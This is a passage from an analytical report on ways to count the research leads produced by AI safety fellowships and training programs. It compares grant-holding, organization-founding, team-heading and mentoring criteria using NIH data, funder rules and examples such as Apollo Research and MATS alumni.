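The number of people who reach the milestone also depends on how the NIH spends its budget. First-time recipients fell 23%, from 2,254 in 2024 to 1,735 in 2025. The NIH attributes this partly to paying for more grants in full at the start, which leaves less money for other grants that year. The training of independent researchers at American laboratories surely didn't worsen that much in one year. Even in a normal year such as 2023, only about 30% of early-stage investigators who applied for R01-equivalent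 grants won one (NIH, 2026).

The National Cancer Institute (NCI), part of the NIH, has used the milestone to judge a training award, the K99/R00. The award pays for up to two years of mentored postdoctoral research, then up to three years of independent research if the holder gets a tenure-track or equivalent job. *Evaluation of the National Cancer Institute (NCI) Pathway to Independence Award (K99/R00)* (Schmidt, Boulanger-Espeut and colleagues, 2024) compared people who won the NCI's version between 2007 and 2017 with unsuccessful applicants and with holders of the F32, a postdoctoral fellowship with no independent phase. The table shows how many in each group had applied for an NIH research project grant as principal investigator, and how many had won an R01 or equivalent, by the end of 2022.

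| Group | Applied for a project grant | Won an R01 or equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| K99/R00 holders | 89.8% | 65.6% |
| Unsuccessful applicants whose proposals reached discussion | 55.9% | 32.4% |
| Unsuccessful applicants whose proposals did not | 47.7% | 18.6% |
| F32 fellows | 38.1% | 20.7% |

K99/R00 holders were twice as likely to win a major grant as the stronger unsuccessful applicants. The award probably helped, since nearly all the holders surveyed by Schmidt and colleagues said it had helped them compete for an independent post. But reviewers had picked these people for their promise, and some would have succeeded without the award. Holders took about ten years to get from PhD to first major grant, the same as the stronger unsuccessful applicants and the F32 fellows.

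The bottom two groups change places between the columns. The weaker unsuccessful applicants ranked above the F32 fellows on applying for a grant but slightly below them on winning one. A funder comparing two training programs could likewise get opposite rankings depending on which threshold it used.

Schmidt and colleagues used grant applications as a sign of independence because universities usually don't let postdocs apply as principal investigators. Applying therefore shows mainly that a person has a faculty job. About 10% of K99/R00 holders never applied, typically because they went to industry, moved to a university abroad or couldn't get a suitable academic post. These figures don't distinguish someone who left to direct research at a drug company from someone who gave up research. *Analysis of NIH K99/R00 awards and the career progression of awardees* (2024) has the same gap in its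 data for the whole NIH. Among K99 holders outside the NIH's own laboratories who had started by 2019, 329 never moved on to the R00, and where they went is unknown.

The study offers some support for the idea that funders judge what matters in a lead. Reviewers scored each K99/R00 application on five criteria, and the score for the research plan correlated most strongly with the overall score (0.78, against 0.65 for the candidate). People who can write a good plan may well be able to choose good problems. But these applicants were still in a mentor's laboratory, and the scores don't separate the applicant's contribution to the plan from the mentor's.

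### Who funds AI safety research

AI safety has no equivalent of the R01. Researchers apply to a changing set of philanthropic, government and company funders, each with its own rules.

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, is one of the largest funders. Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) offered about $40 million over five months. It invited experts as well as people who had barely thought about the topics, and the first step was an application of only 300 words. The money could pay for anything from access to AI models to a new research institute. A later call for AI governance work, which closed in January 2026, was also open to individuals and organizations, according to the listing *Request for Proposals*.

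Many individuals seeking smaller grants applied to the Long-Term Future Fund. EA Funds, which runs it, announced in 2026 that it was closing the fund and starting a Transformative AI Fund to make fast, early-stage grants that are "tolerant of failure". *EA Funds*, an entry in Grantable's grants directory, lists the old fund's usual terms.

The Alignment Project, backed by several governments, AI companies and philanthropies, awarded over £27 million in its first round. AISI had planned a second round for summer 2026, but UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* now lists it as closed and describes a similar program in 2026 as unlikely. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organization, ran its own call in 2026, summarized in *Request for Proposal, Science of Trustworthy AI (2026)*. It also managed a joint call with Google DeepMind and others on the risks of many AI agents interacting, described in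 the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*.

| Funder or call | Usual size | Who can apply |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, 2025 technical call | $50,000 to $5 million | Newcomers and experts, new and existing organizations |
| Long-Term Future Fund | $5,000 to $200,000 | Individuals, nonprofits, universities and others |
| Alignment Project | £50,000 to £1 million | A lead applicant employed by the host organization; independent researchers usually need a host |
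| Schmidt Sciences, trustworthy AI | Up to $1 million, or $1 million to over $5 million | Individuals, teams and institutions |
| Joint multi-agent call | Up to $300,000, or $300,000 to $1 million | Universities and nonprofits; independent researchers need a sponsor or host |

The Survival and Flourishing Fund, by contrast, funds organizations, so its grants say little about which individual leads the research.

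These rules affect who is formally named principal investigator. PhD students can't normally lead an Alignment Project grant, because the lead applicant needs an employment contract with the host. If a shortlisted proposal has a student as its lead, the team has to name an employed member instead, according to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025). Suppose a student had the idea and wrote the proposal, but a postdoc became lead applicant to satisfy the rule. The grant criterion would count the postdoc but not the student.

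The requirement that the project be the person's own design is also hard to check. Shortlisted applicants to the Alignment Project worked with an AISI researcher to refine their proposals, including the scope and methods. This probably improved the projects, and most applicants presumably kept their original idea, but an evaluator can't tell from the award list which ones did.

Coefficient Giving's 2025 call influenced the choice of problem more directly. It listed 21 research areas, starred the funder's favorites, and set a higher bar for three others, including conceptual work on the risks of powerful AI and entirely new agendas for aligning superintelligent systems. The funder noted that the list reflected what its evaluators knew well and might not contain the most important topics. Even so, someone with a new agenda had a harder time getting a grant than someone with a good project in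 a starred area. The grant criterion could easily miss the people Rogers-Smith thought the field most needed to set agendas.

### Project grants and stipends

A project grant pays for a particular piece of research and makes someone responsible for it. A stipend supports a person while they study, and a career-transition grant supports them while they move into the field. Beginners can get a stipend or a career-transition grant without having led anything.

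Coefficient Giving separates project grants from career grants. Its 2025 research call referred individuals at any stage who wanted to build a career on the call's topics to a separate program for career development and transitions. Its biosecurity team does the same with people who want to enter that field but have no specific project in mind. This suggests a simple way to tell the two kinds of grant apart, which is to check whether the applicant had to propose a project to get the money.

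A grant's size and length are poor substitutes for this test. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, offers five-year PhD fellowships in AI existential safety. They pay a stipend of up to $40,000 a year at universities in the US, UK and Canada, plus tuition, fees and $10,000 for research costs, according to Oregon State University's *AI Existential Safety PhD Fellowship 2026*. The stipend alone can total $200,000, which is more than many project grants, but it goes to people who are still learning to do research.

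The NIH makes a similar distinction. According to guidance from Columbia University, a person can receive fellowships, career development awards and training grants and still count as a "new investigator". The same is true of the R00, even though its holders have an independent post and funding at roughly the level of an R01. An R00 holder would probably meet the four conditions for a research lead, so the NIH's standard is stricter than the rule proposed here.

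Some AI safety grants are hard to classify. A grant for "six months' salary to study deception in language models" could support a researcher with a clear plan or a software engineer who wants to try research. If the funder publishes only that line, two evaluators could reasonably disagree. An evaluator could ask the grantee for the proposal, or count only grants whose public description includes a research question.

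### Leads without grants

The biggest group the criterion misses is researchers at AI companies, who get salaries and computing power from their employer and seldom need outside money. Some calls also exclude them, such as the joint multi-agent call, which doesn't let for-profit organizations lead projects even though Google DeepMind is one of its funders. The Alignment Project may give for-profit organizations venture capital in exchange for equity, which wouldn't appear in a list of research grants. It is a serious problem that the criterion misses Olah, one of Rogers-Smith's two examples of people able to set agendas, because he did much of the relevant work as an employee of AI companies.

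Nonprofits with core funding, which supports the whole organization rather than one project, have much the same problem. A researcher there can choose a problem, recruit colleagues and direct the work without applying for a grant. Even when a nonprofit wins a project grant, the public record may name only the organization. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* covers 11 grants worth more than $5 million and lists recipients such as Apollo Research and the California Institute of Technology. An evaluator would have to ask each recipient who led the project.

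The $50,000 minimum would exclude some theorists. Someone who needs only a laptop and living expenses might spend six productive months on a $30,000 grant and not qualify, while an experimenter with the same freedom and a large computing bill would. Lowering the minimum would fix this but let in more beginners.

Counting grant holders can also miss leads who share a grant. At Stanford, John Duchi leads an Alignment Project grant that also involves Benjamin Van Roy and Ramesh Johari, and Van Roy leads a second project, according to Stanford University's *MSE faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*. This gives two leads if we count only project leaders, or three if we count everyone involved. Schmidt and colleagues included people who shared the role of principal investigator, but AI safety funders don't always say whether collaborators have equal responsibility.

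### Grantees who aren't leads

Small grants are the most common way to hold a grant without being a lead. Coefficient Giving's 2025 call included money just for research expenses, such as access to AI models, and expected to decide on small grants after a short written plan and a video call. Getting a grant this way is weak evidence that the recipient can direct research, though the process may be sensible for small sums. The Transformative AI Fund intends to tolerate failure, so it will knowingly give a chance to become leads to people who might turn out to be unable to direct research.

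The size requirement removes many of these people, but not administrators whose names appear on an organization's grant. The Alignment Project's application form asks for the person responsible for the application and their role in the organization. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* requires that person to have authority to start the process on the organization's behalf, which a head of operations could have. The form also asks for relevant research outputs, but these can belong to collaborators. For grants to organizations, an evaluator should therefore look for the person who directs the research rather than whoever signed the forms.

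A principal investigator may also be continuing someone else's research, as new biomedical investigators often did. AI safety funders seem to require fewer preliminary results, since Coefficient Giving welcomed newcomers. The Alignment Project was more cautious, with UK AISI telling career changers that approval was less likely without evidence that they had delivered work in the field. For a recent fellow, that evidence would often be a paper written under a mentor.

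### Which programs the rule favors

The rule favors programs whose alumni go to universities or work independently, because these people need grants. Suppose two programs each have 100 alumni, 20 of whom are research leads. In the first program, 15 of the leads are academics or independent researchers and 5 work at AI companies. In the second, the numbers are reversed. If 60% of the academics and independents have won a qualifying grant and none of the company researchers have, the first program gets credit for 9 leads and the second for 3, even though both produced 20.

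PIBBSS would probably do well under this rule if its fellows return to universities. The Anthropic Fellows Program would do badly if Anthropic hired its most promising fellows. A program could also improve its figures by admitting junior professors, who can apply for grants as soon as they finish. Counting only grants won after the program would not fix this, because the professors might have won them anyway, just as K99/R00 holders' later success doesn't all come from the award.

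A fellow who starts a PhD may be unable to lead an Alignment Project grant for years, so counting grants would make a program that admits undergraduates look worse than one that admits postdocs. Unless new funds make up the difference, fellows who finish in 2026 may also have fewer chances to win a grant than those who finished in 2025, because the Long-Term Future Fund is closing and a similar Alignment Project round is unlikely that year. Comparing programs over the same calendar years, and at the same length of time after fellows finish, would remove some of this distortion.

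An evaluator could try to include company researchers by borrowing the REF's phrase "principal investigator or equivalent". The equivalent might be someone whose employer gave them staff and computing power for a project they proposed. But AI companies rarely publish these decisions, so the count would depend on what alumni and their managers chose to report. The rule would then lose its main advantages, an outside judge and a public record.

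## Does founding an organization or heading a team make someone a lead?

The grant criterion can exclude both a company researcher who runs a team and someone who runs a nonprofit but has never held a grant in their own name. Both look like research leads, but a founder starts an organization and persuades others to fund it, whereas a team head usually gets the post from an employer that already has the money.

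The two therefore need separate rules, though the same four conditions work for both.

| Condition | Founding an organization | Heading a team in an existing one |
|---|---|---|
| Main activity | The organization mainly does research | The team mainly does research |
| Direction | The founder decides what it studies, alone or with co-founders | The head decides what the team studies, within the employer's broad goals |
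| Size | At least two other researchers work there | At least two other researchers report to the head |
| Duration | It operated for at least a year under the founder | The person has headed research teams for at least a year in total |

The minimum size excludes one-person organizations, which cost little to register. It is somewhat arbitrary, like the $50,000 minimum for grants. A founder who also heads a team inside their own organization counts only as a founder, so that a combined total doesn't include anyone twice.

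An evaluator can check most of this from public sources, at least for founders. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) lists organizations with their founding years, closure years and staff numbers. The condition about direction is the hardest to check, because a staff page shows people's titles but not who chose the research.

### MATS's 10% figure

The best-known figure for founders comes from MATS, which said in the call for applications to its ninth program that 10% of the alumni who graduated before 2025 had co-founded active AI safety or security startups. The same percentage has since appeared with several different descriptions.

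| Source | What the 10% did | Which alumni |
|---|---|---|
| MATS, ninth program | Co-founded active AI safety or security startups | Graduated before 2025 |
| Kidd, fundraising appeal | Founded AI safety organizations or teams | Graduated before 2025 |
| MATS, summer 2026 program | Co-founded AI safety startups | All alumni |
| MATS, autumn 2026 program | Co-founded active AI safety startups | Graduated before 2025 |
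| *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* | Founded their own AI safety organizations | Graduated before 2025 |

Taken literally, these are different counts. Only Kidd's version would include an alumnus who started a team inside Anthropic. The summer 2026 version includes people who graduated in 2025 and had only months to start anything, which should lower the percentage. But it also drops the word "active", which should raise it. Most likely somebody made one count and later writers reworded it. The calls that give examples list six startups each, too few for an outsider to reconstruct the figure.

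"Co-founded" can describe the person who chose the research or someone who handles contracts and hiring. "Startup" can refer to a nonprofit, and Kidd has used "nonprofit startups" for a list that includes Apollo Research and the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group.

The word "active" makes MATS's count depend on whether an organization is still operating. Founders who led research at a nonprofit for three good years drop out of the count if it then closes. The rule proposed here keeps them because it requires only one year of operation. MATS's version is better for a funder who wants to know how many alumni organizations exist today.

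The most contentious part is whether an organization counts as "AI safety." In the comments on Kidd's *AI safety undervalues founders*, an essay urging more people to start organizations, one reader took the founders of Anthropic, OpenAI and arguably DeepMind to be the central examples. Kidd's own examples were mostly nonprofits, including training programs such as BlueDot and MATS itself. Kidd also praised seven organizations that the incubator Halcyon Futures had helped launch. A commenter was excited about two of them, quite negative about one, and confused or neutral about the rest. If informed people disagree this much, a program that decides for itself which of its alumni's startups count can be very generous.

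Joint founding also causes a problem. Suppose programs A and B are the same size. Thirty alumni of A founded ten startups in groups of three, while 20 alumni of B each founded one with people from elsewhere. A has more founders (30 to 20), but B has more organizations (20 to 10). If only one person in each of A's groups decides what the organization studies, A has produced ten research leads by this rule. MATS's figure counts people, so a startup with four alumni founders adds as much to it as four startups with one alumni founder each.

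Counting each of three co-founders as a third would fix the count of organizations but undercount leads, because three people who really do set the direction together are three leads. Publishing both numbers is better. MIT News' *New report outlines MIT's global entrepreneurial impact* does this for the university's alumni, reporting that 25% had founded companies and, separately, that alumni had started an estimated 30,200 companies still active in 2014.

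### Apollo Research

Apollo Research fits the founding rule well. At its launch, Apollo Research (2023) described itself as a research organization for "evals", tests of what AI models can do and how they behave. It planned to work on detecting deception by AI models, partly through these tests and partly by studying the models' internals. Its CEO, Marius Hobbhahn, attended MATS in the winter of 2022–23.

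Apollo Research has operated for more than three years and has far more than two researchers. It is leaving its fiscal sponsor, an organization that provides a legal home for projects, to become a public benefit corporation. An evaluator who took the founding date from a company register could therefore underestimate Apollo's age by years.

It is harder to say how many leads Apollo's founding produced. Seven people signed the launch post, *Announcing Apollo Research* (Hobbhahn, beren and colleagues, 2023). Apollo called this an unusually large starting team and explained that many of them had worked together before and all agreed on the agenda. But someone can agree with an agenda without having set it, and can be on a starting team without being a co-founder.

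According to a 2023 Apollo Research job advertisement, Mikita Balesni and Jérémy Scheurer, both titled "Evals Researcher", spearheaded the evals work with advice from Hobbhahn, and Lucius Bushnaq and Dan Braun did the same for interpretability with advice from Lee Sharkey. A later advertisement said that Hobbhahn managed an evals team of six, whose members led individual projects. A strict evaluator might count only Hobbhahn and Sharkey as leads, while a generous one would count all six people named in the first advertisement. The generous count is closer to what Rogers-Smith meant by a lead if Apollo expected the other four to choose projects as well as run them.

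MATS's recruiting page, *Launch your career in AI alignment & security*, quotes Hobbhahn as saying that Apollo "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS." His reason is that founders need to know and trust each other, and it is hard to find people who have similar agendas and are also enjoyable to work with. At MATS, future colleagues could watch each other's research progress without committing to anything.

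This is good evidence that MATS helped create Apollo, though it comes from a grateful alumnus. It is much weaker evidence that MATS turned Hobbhahn into a research lead, since he had already done independent alignment research and a PhD in machine learning. By his account, MATS mainly supplied the introductions. A program could therefore deserve credit for an organization even if its founders would have become leads separately without it.

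MATS got similar answers in its 2024 survey of alumni from its first four programs, which 72 people (46%) completed. The founders of Cadenza Labs, for example, thought that probably no version of it would have existed without MATS. But the survey mentioned founding only as an example of "other impactful outcomes", in a question that MATS expected most people to skip, so it can't be used to count founders.

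### The Center for AI Policy

Thomas Larsen attended MATS twice, worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, then left to found the Center for AI Policy in Washington. Its launch announcement described it as an advocacy organization, in contrast to the many organizations that develop ideas for later use. It had drafted legislation for a federal authority that would license advanced AI systems, monitor the hardware they run on, and have emergency powers to stop dangerous development. The three staff members named in the announcement were Larsen as CEO, a legislative director and a chief operating officer.

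Larsen founded an organization to reduce risks from AI and decided its direction, so he would count under a loose reading of "co-founded an AI safety startup". He doesn't count under the founding rule, because the organization's main activity was persuading Congress and none of the named posts was a research post. A funder who wants more research leads therefore shouldn't count the Center for AI Policy as a source of them, though this isn't a criticism of its work.

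The organization also shows how much a count can depend on requiring startups to be active. By 2025 Larsen no longer ran it. Green-Lowe, the former legislative director, had become executive director and warned that it would have to close unless it found money within 30 days. Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* reported that it did close for lack of funding. Larsen would therefore have added one to a count of active startups in 2024 and nothing to a count in 2026. The closure is also poor evidence about Larsen's abilities, since someone else was in charge by then.

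Larsen may still be a research lead. MATS lists him as a researcher at the AI Futures Project and credits him with a detailed overview of approaches to AI safety. An evaluator should disregard the fact that he founded an organization and check him against the other criteria. The same applies to Kay Kozaronek, another MATS alumnus, whose new organization, AI Safety Connect, brings together diplomats and AI safety experts.

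### Team heads inside companies

Some team heads are easy to identify. Joseph Bloom, who attended MATS, is Head of Model Transparency at the UK's AI Security Institute, and MATS's website mentions research that his team published. An outsider can therefore tell that he heads a research team and roughly what it studies.

Leads are much harder to identify at AI companies. Dan Valentine, another alumnus, is a "Member of Technical Staff" at Anthropic. In MATS's 2024 survey, an alumnus who was about to join Evan Hubinger's team at Anthropic gave the same title. A new team member and the head of a team of ten could both have it, so the title doesn't show whether someone is a lead. Many of Apollo's staff are now Members of Technical Staff too, so the practice extends beyond the largest companies. A count based on job titles would include Bloom but miss someone doing the same job at Anthropic.

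An organization chart would show who heads a team, but companies rarely publish one. Outsiders learn about reporting lines mostly by accident, as when Kidd mentioned the person at Anthropic with 18 direct reports. Author lists help a little because the last author is often the senior person, but on a large company paper that could be the team head, the head's manager or an outside adviser.

Teams also change quickly. OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in July 2023, with Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike as its heads, and disbanded it in May 2024. If the rule required a year in one post, that post would not qualify either of them, so the rule adds up time across teams. But an evaluator working from LinkedIn profiles may see the same job title through two reorganizations and be unable to tell when the person gained or lost a team.

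There seems to be no public count, for any of the programs, of alumni who head teams. Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* covers 647 LinkedIn profiles of current and former fellows from nine fellowships. It reports who attended several fellowships and roughly how many still work in AI safety, but not who founded or heads anything. An analysis of MATS's alumni survey from the third quarter of 2025 reports employers, funding and publications, but not rank. When a reader asked MATS in 2024 how many alumni worked at AI companies, MATS replied that it was separately researching where each of them had ended up. A list of employers would be a good starting point, but it would not show which alumni head teams.

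The simplest solution is to ask alumni whether they decide what at least two other researchers work on. MIT's survey included a somewhat similar question, and 55% of respondents said they had been actively involved in leading product or project development at existing firms, over twice the share who had founded companies. The question was imprecise, and people tend to overstate their own leadership. But if AI safety is at all similar, counting only founders leaves out most of the people who lead.

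### Does founding show independence?

The case for the founding rule is that founders have to rely on their own judgment. Neel Nanda, a MATS mentor who studies the inner workings of neural networks, made this point in reply to Kidd's essay. He wrote that founders constantly have to judge what is best, often without clear feedback when they are wrong, and that unlike people in many entry-level jobs, they don't really have mentors to defer to. This is close to Kidd's idea of owning a threat model and a theory of change. Someone who runs a research organization for a year will have to make many decisions that no mentor anticipated, while a grantee can follow a mentor's suggestions for six months.

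Nanda meant this as a warning. He thought most attempts to found organizations in his own area were doomed, even though they could work within an existing agenda. That possibility also weakens the case for the rule, because a founder who hires people to carry out a well-known agenda may be independent only organizationally.

Founding an organization also depends on things that have little to do with choosing good research, such as appetite for risk. Żurek points out that many organizations collapse quickly, and that people who devote their careers to reducing risk are probably not very tolerant of it themselves. Kidd agrees that the skeptical, cautious thinking that draws people to AI safety differs from the style that wins over investors. A careful theorist with excellent judgment may therefore choose to take a job instead of founding an organization.

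Founding an organization also takes money. Apollo announced itself at the end of May 2023, and the next month Open Philanthropy recommended a $1,535,480 grant for its startup costs (*Apollo Research — Startup Funding*, 2023). Personal connections can also help founders raise smaller sums. On the funding platform Manifund, a donor to Apollo explained that its agenda was close to the one they would have designed, and that they had mentored Hobbhahn and trusted his competence (*Hire 3 additional AI safety research engineers / scientists*). The donor's decision was sensible and well informed, but an equally able researcher whom no donor had mentored would have had a harder time raising money. Kidd similarly thinks MATS would have struggled to grow without the connections he made at one workshop.

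Investors can also change what a founder works on. A commenter on Kidd's essay argued that very few AI safety ideas suit venture capital, so founders who need it may work on things that appeal to investors but do little for safety.

Żurek doubts that a great researcher is likely to be a great leader, because leadership takes different skills. Kidd accepts that not every great researcher would be a great founder, and that founders without research skills can help AI safety through advocacy, products or training. But he thinks the founders of research startups should be strong researchers.

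These objections mostly concern the people the rule misses. Someone who has directed a research organization with at least two other researchers for a year is very probably a research lead, even if luck and connections helped. But someone who hasn't founded anything may be just as good at choosing research and prefer a salary. The founding rule should therefore have a great many false negatives but few false positives, provided the evaluator checks all four conditions.

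Counting team heads as leads should, in principle, miss fewer real leads than counting founders, because heading a team doesn't require a willingness to take risks or access to donors. But the false positives are harder to remove. An employer may promote someone for being good with people, or because the team grew and they had been there longest. The employer may also choose which research problems the team works on. A team head who only decides how to meet a target set by executives is independent under the National Research Council's looser definition, but not under the stricter one that suits research leads.

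### Which programs gain and lose

The founding rule favors programs where future co-founders get to know each other. If Hobbhahn is right about trust, 12 weeks in a shared office should produce more organizations than a part-time remote program such as SPAR, even if SPAR's participants are equally good at research. Astra should also do well because it admits people who intend to found something. GovAI and the Anthropic Fellows Program would do worse if most of their alumni take jobs.

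Incubators would rank highest under a loose version of the rule, although they exist to start organizations rather than to train researchers. They would also share credit for some founders with the fellowships. MATS and the incubator Seldon Lab, for example, could both count Quentin Feuillade-Montixi. He attended MATS, co-founded PRISM Eval, which built a system for automatically attacking AI models to find their weaknesses, and was later founding a second company at Seldon Lab.

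MATS's autumn 2026 program has a new founding and field-building track for "entrepreneurial generalists" who want to launch AI safety initiatives. If the track succeeds, it will raise the percentage of alumni who have co-founded startups. It may add few research leads, because many of the initiatives will presumably be training programs, advocacy groups or events. To interpret the 10% figure, readers will need to know which track the founders came from.

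The heading rule favors programs that send people to large organizations, as long as it is possible to find out who heads each team. The Anthropic Fellows Program could do very well if Anthropic hires and promotes its fellows, but it might score zero in a count based on public titles. Programs whose alumni join government institutes or universities would look better than they should, because a "Head of Model Transparency" or a professor with a laboratory is easy to find. PIBBSS could therefore gain here too.

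Both rules put young programs at a disadvantage because their alumni have had less time to found an organization or become head of a team. About five months after its spring 2024 extension ended, MATS reported that one of the 36 scholars in it had become a co-founder. Stanford (2025) found that 52% of companies founded by its MBA graduates started three or more years after graduation. Someone who joins a company as a junior researcher probably takes at least as long to become head of a team.

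## Does supervising junior researchers make someone a lead?

Under the supervision criterion, a lead is anyone whom a training program, university or employer names as the supervisor of at least one junior researcher's project. This includes both a professor with a full laboratory and someone who met one student every week for three months. Researchers can satisfy this criterion long before they could found an organization or head a team.

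The case for this rule is that employers say the field has too few senior people to supervise its newcomers, and counting supervisors measures that shortage directly. Grant and startup counts may not correlate with it. New supervisors also reduce the shortage, because each can train several people. In the winter 2024–25 program at MATS, the median scholar (then the program's word for a fellow) shared a mentor with two others.

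The rule is also easy to apply, because many programs publish their mentors' names, and it covers people who are hard to classify under the other rules. For example, Jérémy Scheurer of Apollo Research was a MATS mentor in winter 2023–24, but he would count as a lead under the founding rule only if that rule were read generously.

### Who can be a mentor

SPAR's requirements for mentors depend on their experience. Senior graduate students, postdocs, faculty and technical staff at AI companies can propose any AI safety project. Junior graduate students and MATS scholars can propose one close to their own research. Anyone else needs clear credentials for leading the project they propose, and SPAR considers undergraduates only in exceptional cases. Mentors are unpaid and typically spend 2 to 10 hours a week on a project, which can have a single mentee. At two hours a week, someone could meet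 the supervision criterion with about 26 hours of work over three months, while still a trainee elsewhere.

A person can be a beginner in one area and a competent supervisor in another. In June 2025 Aashiq Muhamed was a fellow at the Future Impact Group, working under three mentors on AI and decision theory. Two months later Muhamed announced a mentoring post at SPAR on sparse autoencoders, a tool for finding meaningful patterns inside neural networks. Muhamed had already published research on that tool. A rule that excluded everyone still in training would leave out supervisors like this.

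MATS is much more selective. For winter 2024–25, 87 people applied to be mentors and asked for 223 scholars in total, when MATS expected to accept about 80. It recruited 12 advisors from safety nonprofits, AI companies, policy think tanks and grantmakers, and at least three of them reviewed each application, except one that came in late. MATS generally accepted applicants with an average rating of 7 out of 10 or higher, and some of those between 5 and 7 to make the research more varied.

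Being a MATS mentor is therefore better evidence of being a research lead than being a SPAR mentor. But the number of MATS mentors is a poor measure of how many supervisors the field has, because MATS chose its cut-offs partly to fit its 80 places. With room for 160 scholars, it would presumably have accepted more of the lower-rated applicants, and the count of leads would have risen without anyone becoming a better researcher. The 223 requests also suggest that many people were willing to supervise that winter, though good supervisors may still have been scarce.

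Not being a MATS mentor is weak evidence that someone isn't a lead. When MATS chose mentors for winter 2023–24, it considered whether a candidate already had plenty of students from a university, in which case MATS could add little. Other leads never apply. Of the mentors who answered a survey that winter, 95% said that supervising one more scholar would have taken time from their own projects. A theorist who is making good progress alone may reasonably choose not to mentor.

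### AI Safety Camp's "research leads"

For its 2025 edition, AI Safety Camp invited people with a project idea to become a "Research Lead", the
 title that evaluators are looking for. Each lead would recruit an online team and guide its work for three months. Applicants qualified if they had finished one year of a PhD, an internship at an AI safety organization, or a research program such as MATS, PIBBSS or the camp itself. They didn't need an original idea, as long as they understood the one they proposed and cited its source.

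AI Safety Camp has changed the title over the years. It promised participants an "experienced research lead" in 2023 and only "a research lead" in 2024. It used "Research Lead" in its 2025 invitation but called the same people project leads when it published that edition's projects. Its 2026 invitation also uses "Project Lead", with the same requirements for research projects. An evaluator who searched for "research lead" would find some in 2025 and none in 2026, although the job had hardly changed.

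"Project lead" is a more accurate title than "research lead" because some AI Safety Camp projects aren't research. One 2026 project aimed to help consumers pressure AI companies. According to the camp's published outputs, a 2025 team worked on expanding PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to AI development. Organizing such a campaign may be valuable, but it doesn't make someone a research lead.

AI Safety Camp listed 27 public projects for its 11th edition, in 2026. Nobody may lead more than one project, so counting everyone with the title of lead would add at least 27 people from a single edition of a part-time program. In a fundraising appeal, AI Safety Camp described itself as primarily a training program in which people "get to try a role". Many of the 27 were presumably trying out the role of lead, and some will have found that it didn't suit them.

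Still, AI Safety Camp's application tests something close to what Kidd meant by owning a threat model and a theory of change. The camp judges applicants partly on how their project would make the world safer and on whether it could speed up dangerous AI development. SPAR's page for mentors lists no requirement this specific. The camp's organizers help applicants improve their proposals and judge only the improved version, so a good theory of change may be partly the organizers' work.

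### Programs that appoint their own alumni

Under the supervision rule, a training program raises its score each time it appoints one of its own alumni as a mentor. The grant and founding rules mostly avoid this problem.

Suppose programs A and B each have 100 alumni, 10 of them ready to supervise. Program A appoints 15 of its alumni as mentors, including some who aren't ready. Program B hires professors instead, and three of its alumni mentor for other programs. If everyone who supervises counts as a lead, A's rate is 15% and B's is 3%, although they trained the same number of capable supervisors. A could reach 20% next year by appointing five more alumni.

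An evaluator can reduce this circularity by ignoring appointments made by the program being scored. If three of A's alumni also mentor elsewhere, A and B then tie at 3%. Some circularity remains because programs rely on each other's judgment. SPAR's rules list MATS scholars as acceptable mentors, and AI Safety Camp treats completing MATS as enough research experience to lead a project. A MATS alumnus can therefore get a supervising post partly because they attended MATS, and the post then counts as evidence that MATS produces leads.

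Outside review helps, and MATS uses it to select mentors, but MATS chose the 12 reviewers and described them only with summary statistics. A reader commented that these statistics weren't informative and that a list of names would be ideal, since it would make particular people accountable. Without names, outsiders can't tell how many of the reviewers were MATS mentors or alumni.

This circularity is a problem when a funder uses the number to decide which program trains people better. A funder who only wants more supervision can mostly ignore it, because an alumnus who comes back to mentor three fellows is still providing supervision.

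Adding up several programs' mentor lists creates a different error, because the same people appear on many of them. According to MATS, the biosecurity researcher Gary Abel has mentored for SPAR, MATS, ERA and a Coefficient Giving program, so adding those four lists without removing duplicates would count him four times.

### Nina Panickssery

The rule's main strength is that it can count people who work at companies as leads. According to MATS's profile *Nina Panickssery*, Panickssery worked under Evan Hubinger in the summer 2023 program. Her research there led to a paper on steering the language model Llama 2 by changing its internal activity as it runs. The paper won an Outstanding Paper Award at ACL 2024, a major conference on language technology. She joined Anthropic as a research scientist and has since mentored several SPAR and MATS cohorts on alignment projects.

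Panickssery easily qualifies as a lead under the supervision rule. She probably wouldn't qualify under the grant rule, because Anthropic pays her salary. She wouldn't qualify under the founding rule either unless she heads a team, and an outsider can't tell whether she does, since her current title is "Member of Technical Staff".

According to her MATS mentor page, she works at Anthropic on pretraining data, the text a language model first learns from. An evaluator who looked only at her job might leave her off a list of AI safety research leads. The REF's test of independence might also exclude her, because it wasn't meant to cover research outside a person's contracted duties. But SPAR lets mentors choose their projects, so her repeated mentoring there is reasonable evidence that she picks alignment problems and directs other people's work on them.

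Her MATS mentoring is harder to interpret. In the stream that Anthropic's mentors now run together, MATS lets fellows pitch their own projects or choose from the mentors' pitches, and several mentors may supervise one project. If Panickssery mentored under similar arrangements, a list of mentors would not show whether she, a colleague or the fellow came up with the research idea.

### Supervisors and research managers

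Supervising also differs from managing. Research managers at MATS can greatly improve a project without choosing any part of it. In winter 2023–24, mentors told MATS that research management was worth a median of $3,000 to them and let them accomplish a median of 10% more.

Żurek points out in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* that a great research manager needn't be a great researcher. But she also gives research managers as an example of senior people who could mentor juniors, so a count of supervisors could easily include them. One research manager at MATS, who spent 12 years at Google studying how people use its products, has also been a SPAR mentor. He meets the supervision criterion because of his SPAR mentoring, not his job at MATS.

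Companies often give the two roles to one line manager, but that manager may hold weekly meetings and write performance reviews while somebody else sets the direction. The person at Anthropic with 18 direct reports can hardly have designed and closely supervised 18 separate projects, so an evaluator would have to ask those 18 people who designs and supervises their work.

### A stricter rule

An evaluator could remove most of these false positives by counting only people who have designed at least two projects and supervised each until the team published a research result.

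| Person | Basic rule | Stricter rule |
|---|---|---|
| Professor whose students regularly publish on problems the professor set | Counts | Counts |
| MATS scholar supervising a first SPAR project | Counts | Doesn't count yet |
| AI Safety Camp lead whose team ran a publicity campaign | Counts if the evaluator goes by title | Doesn't count |
| Mentor whose fellows all choose their own projects | Counts | Doesn't count |
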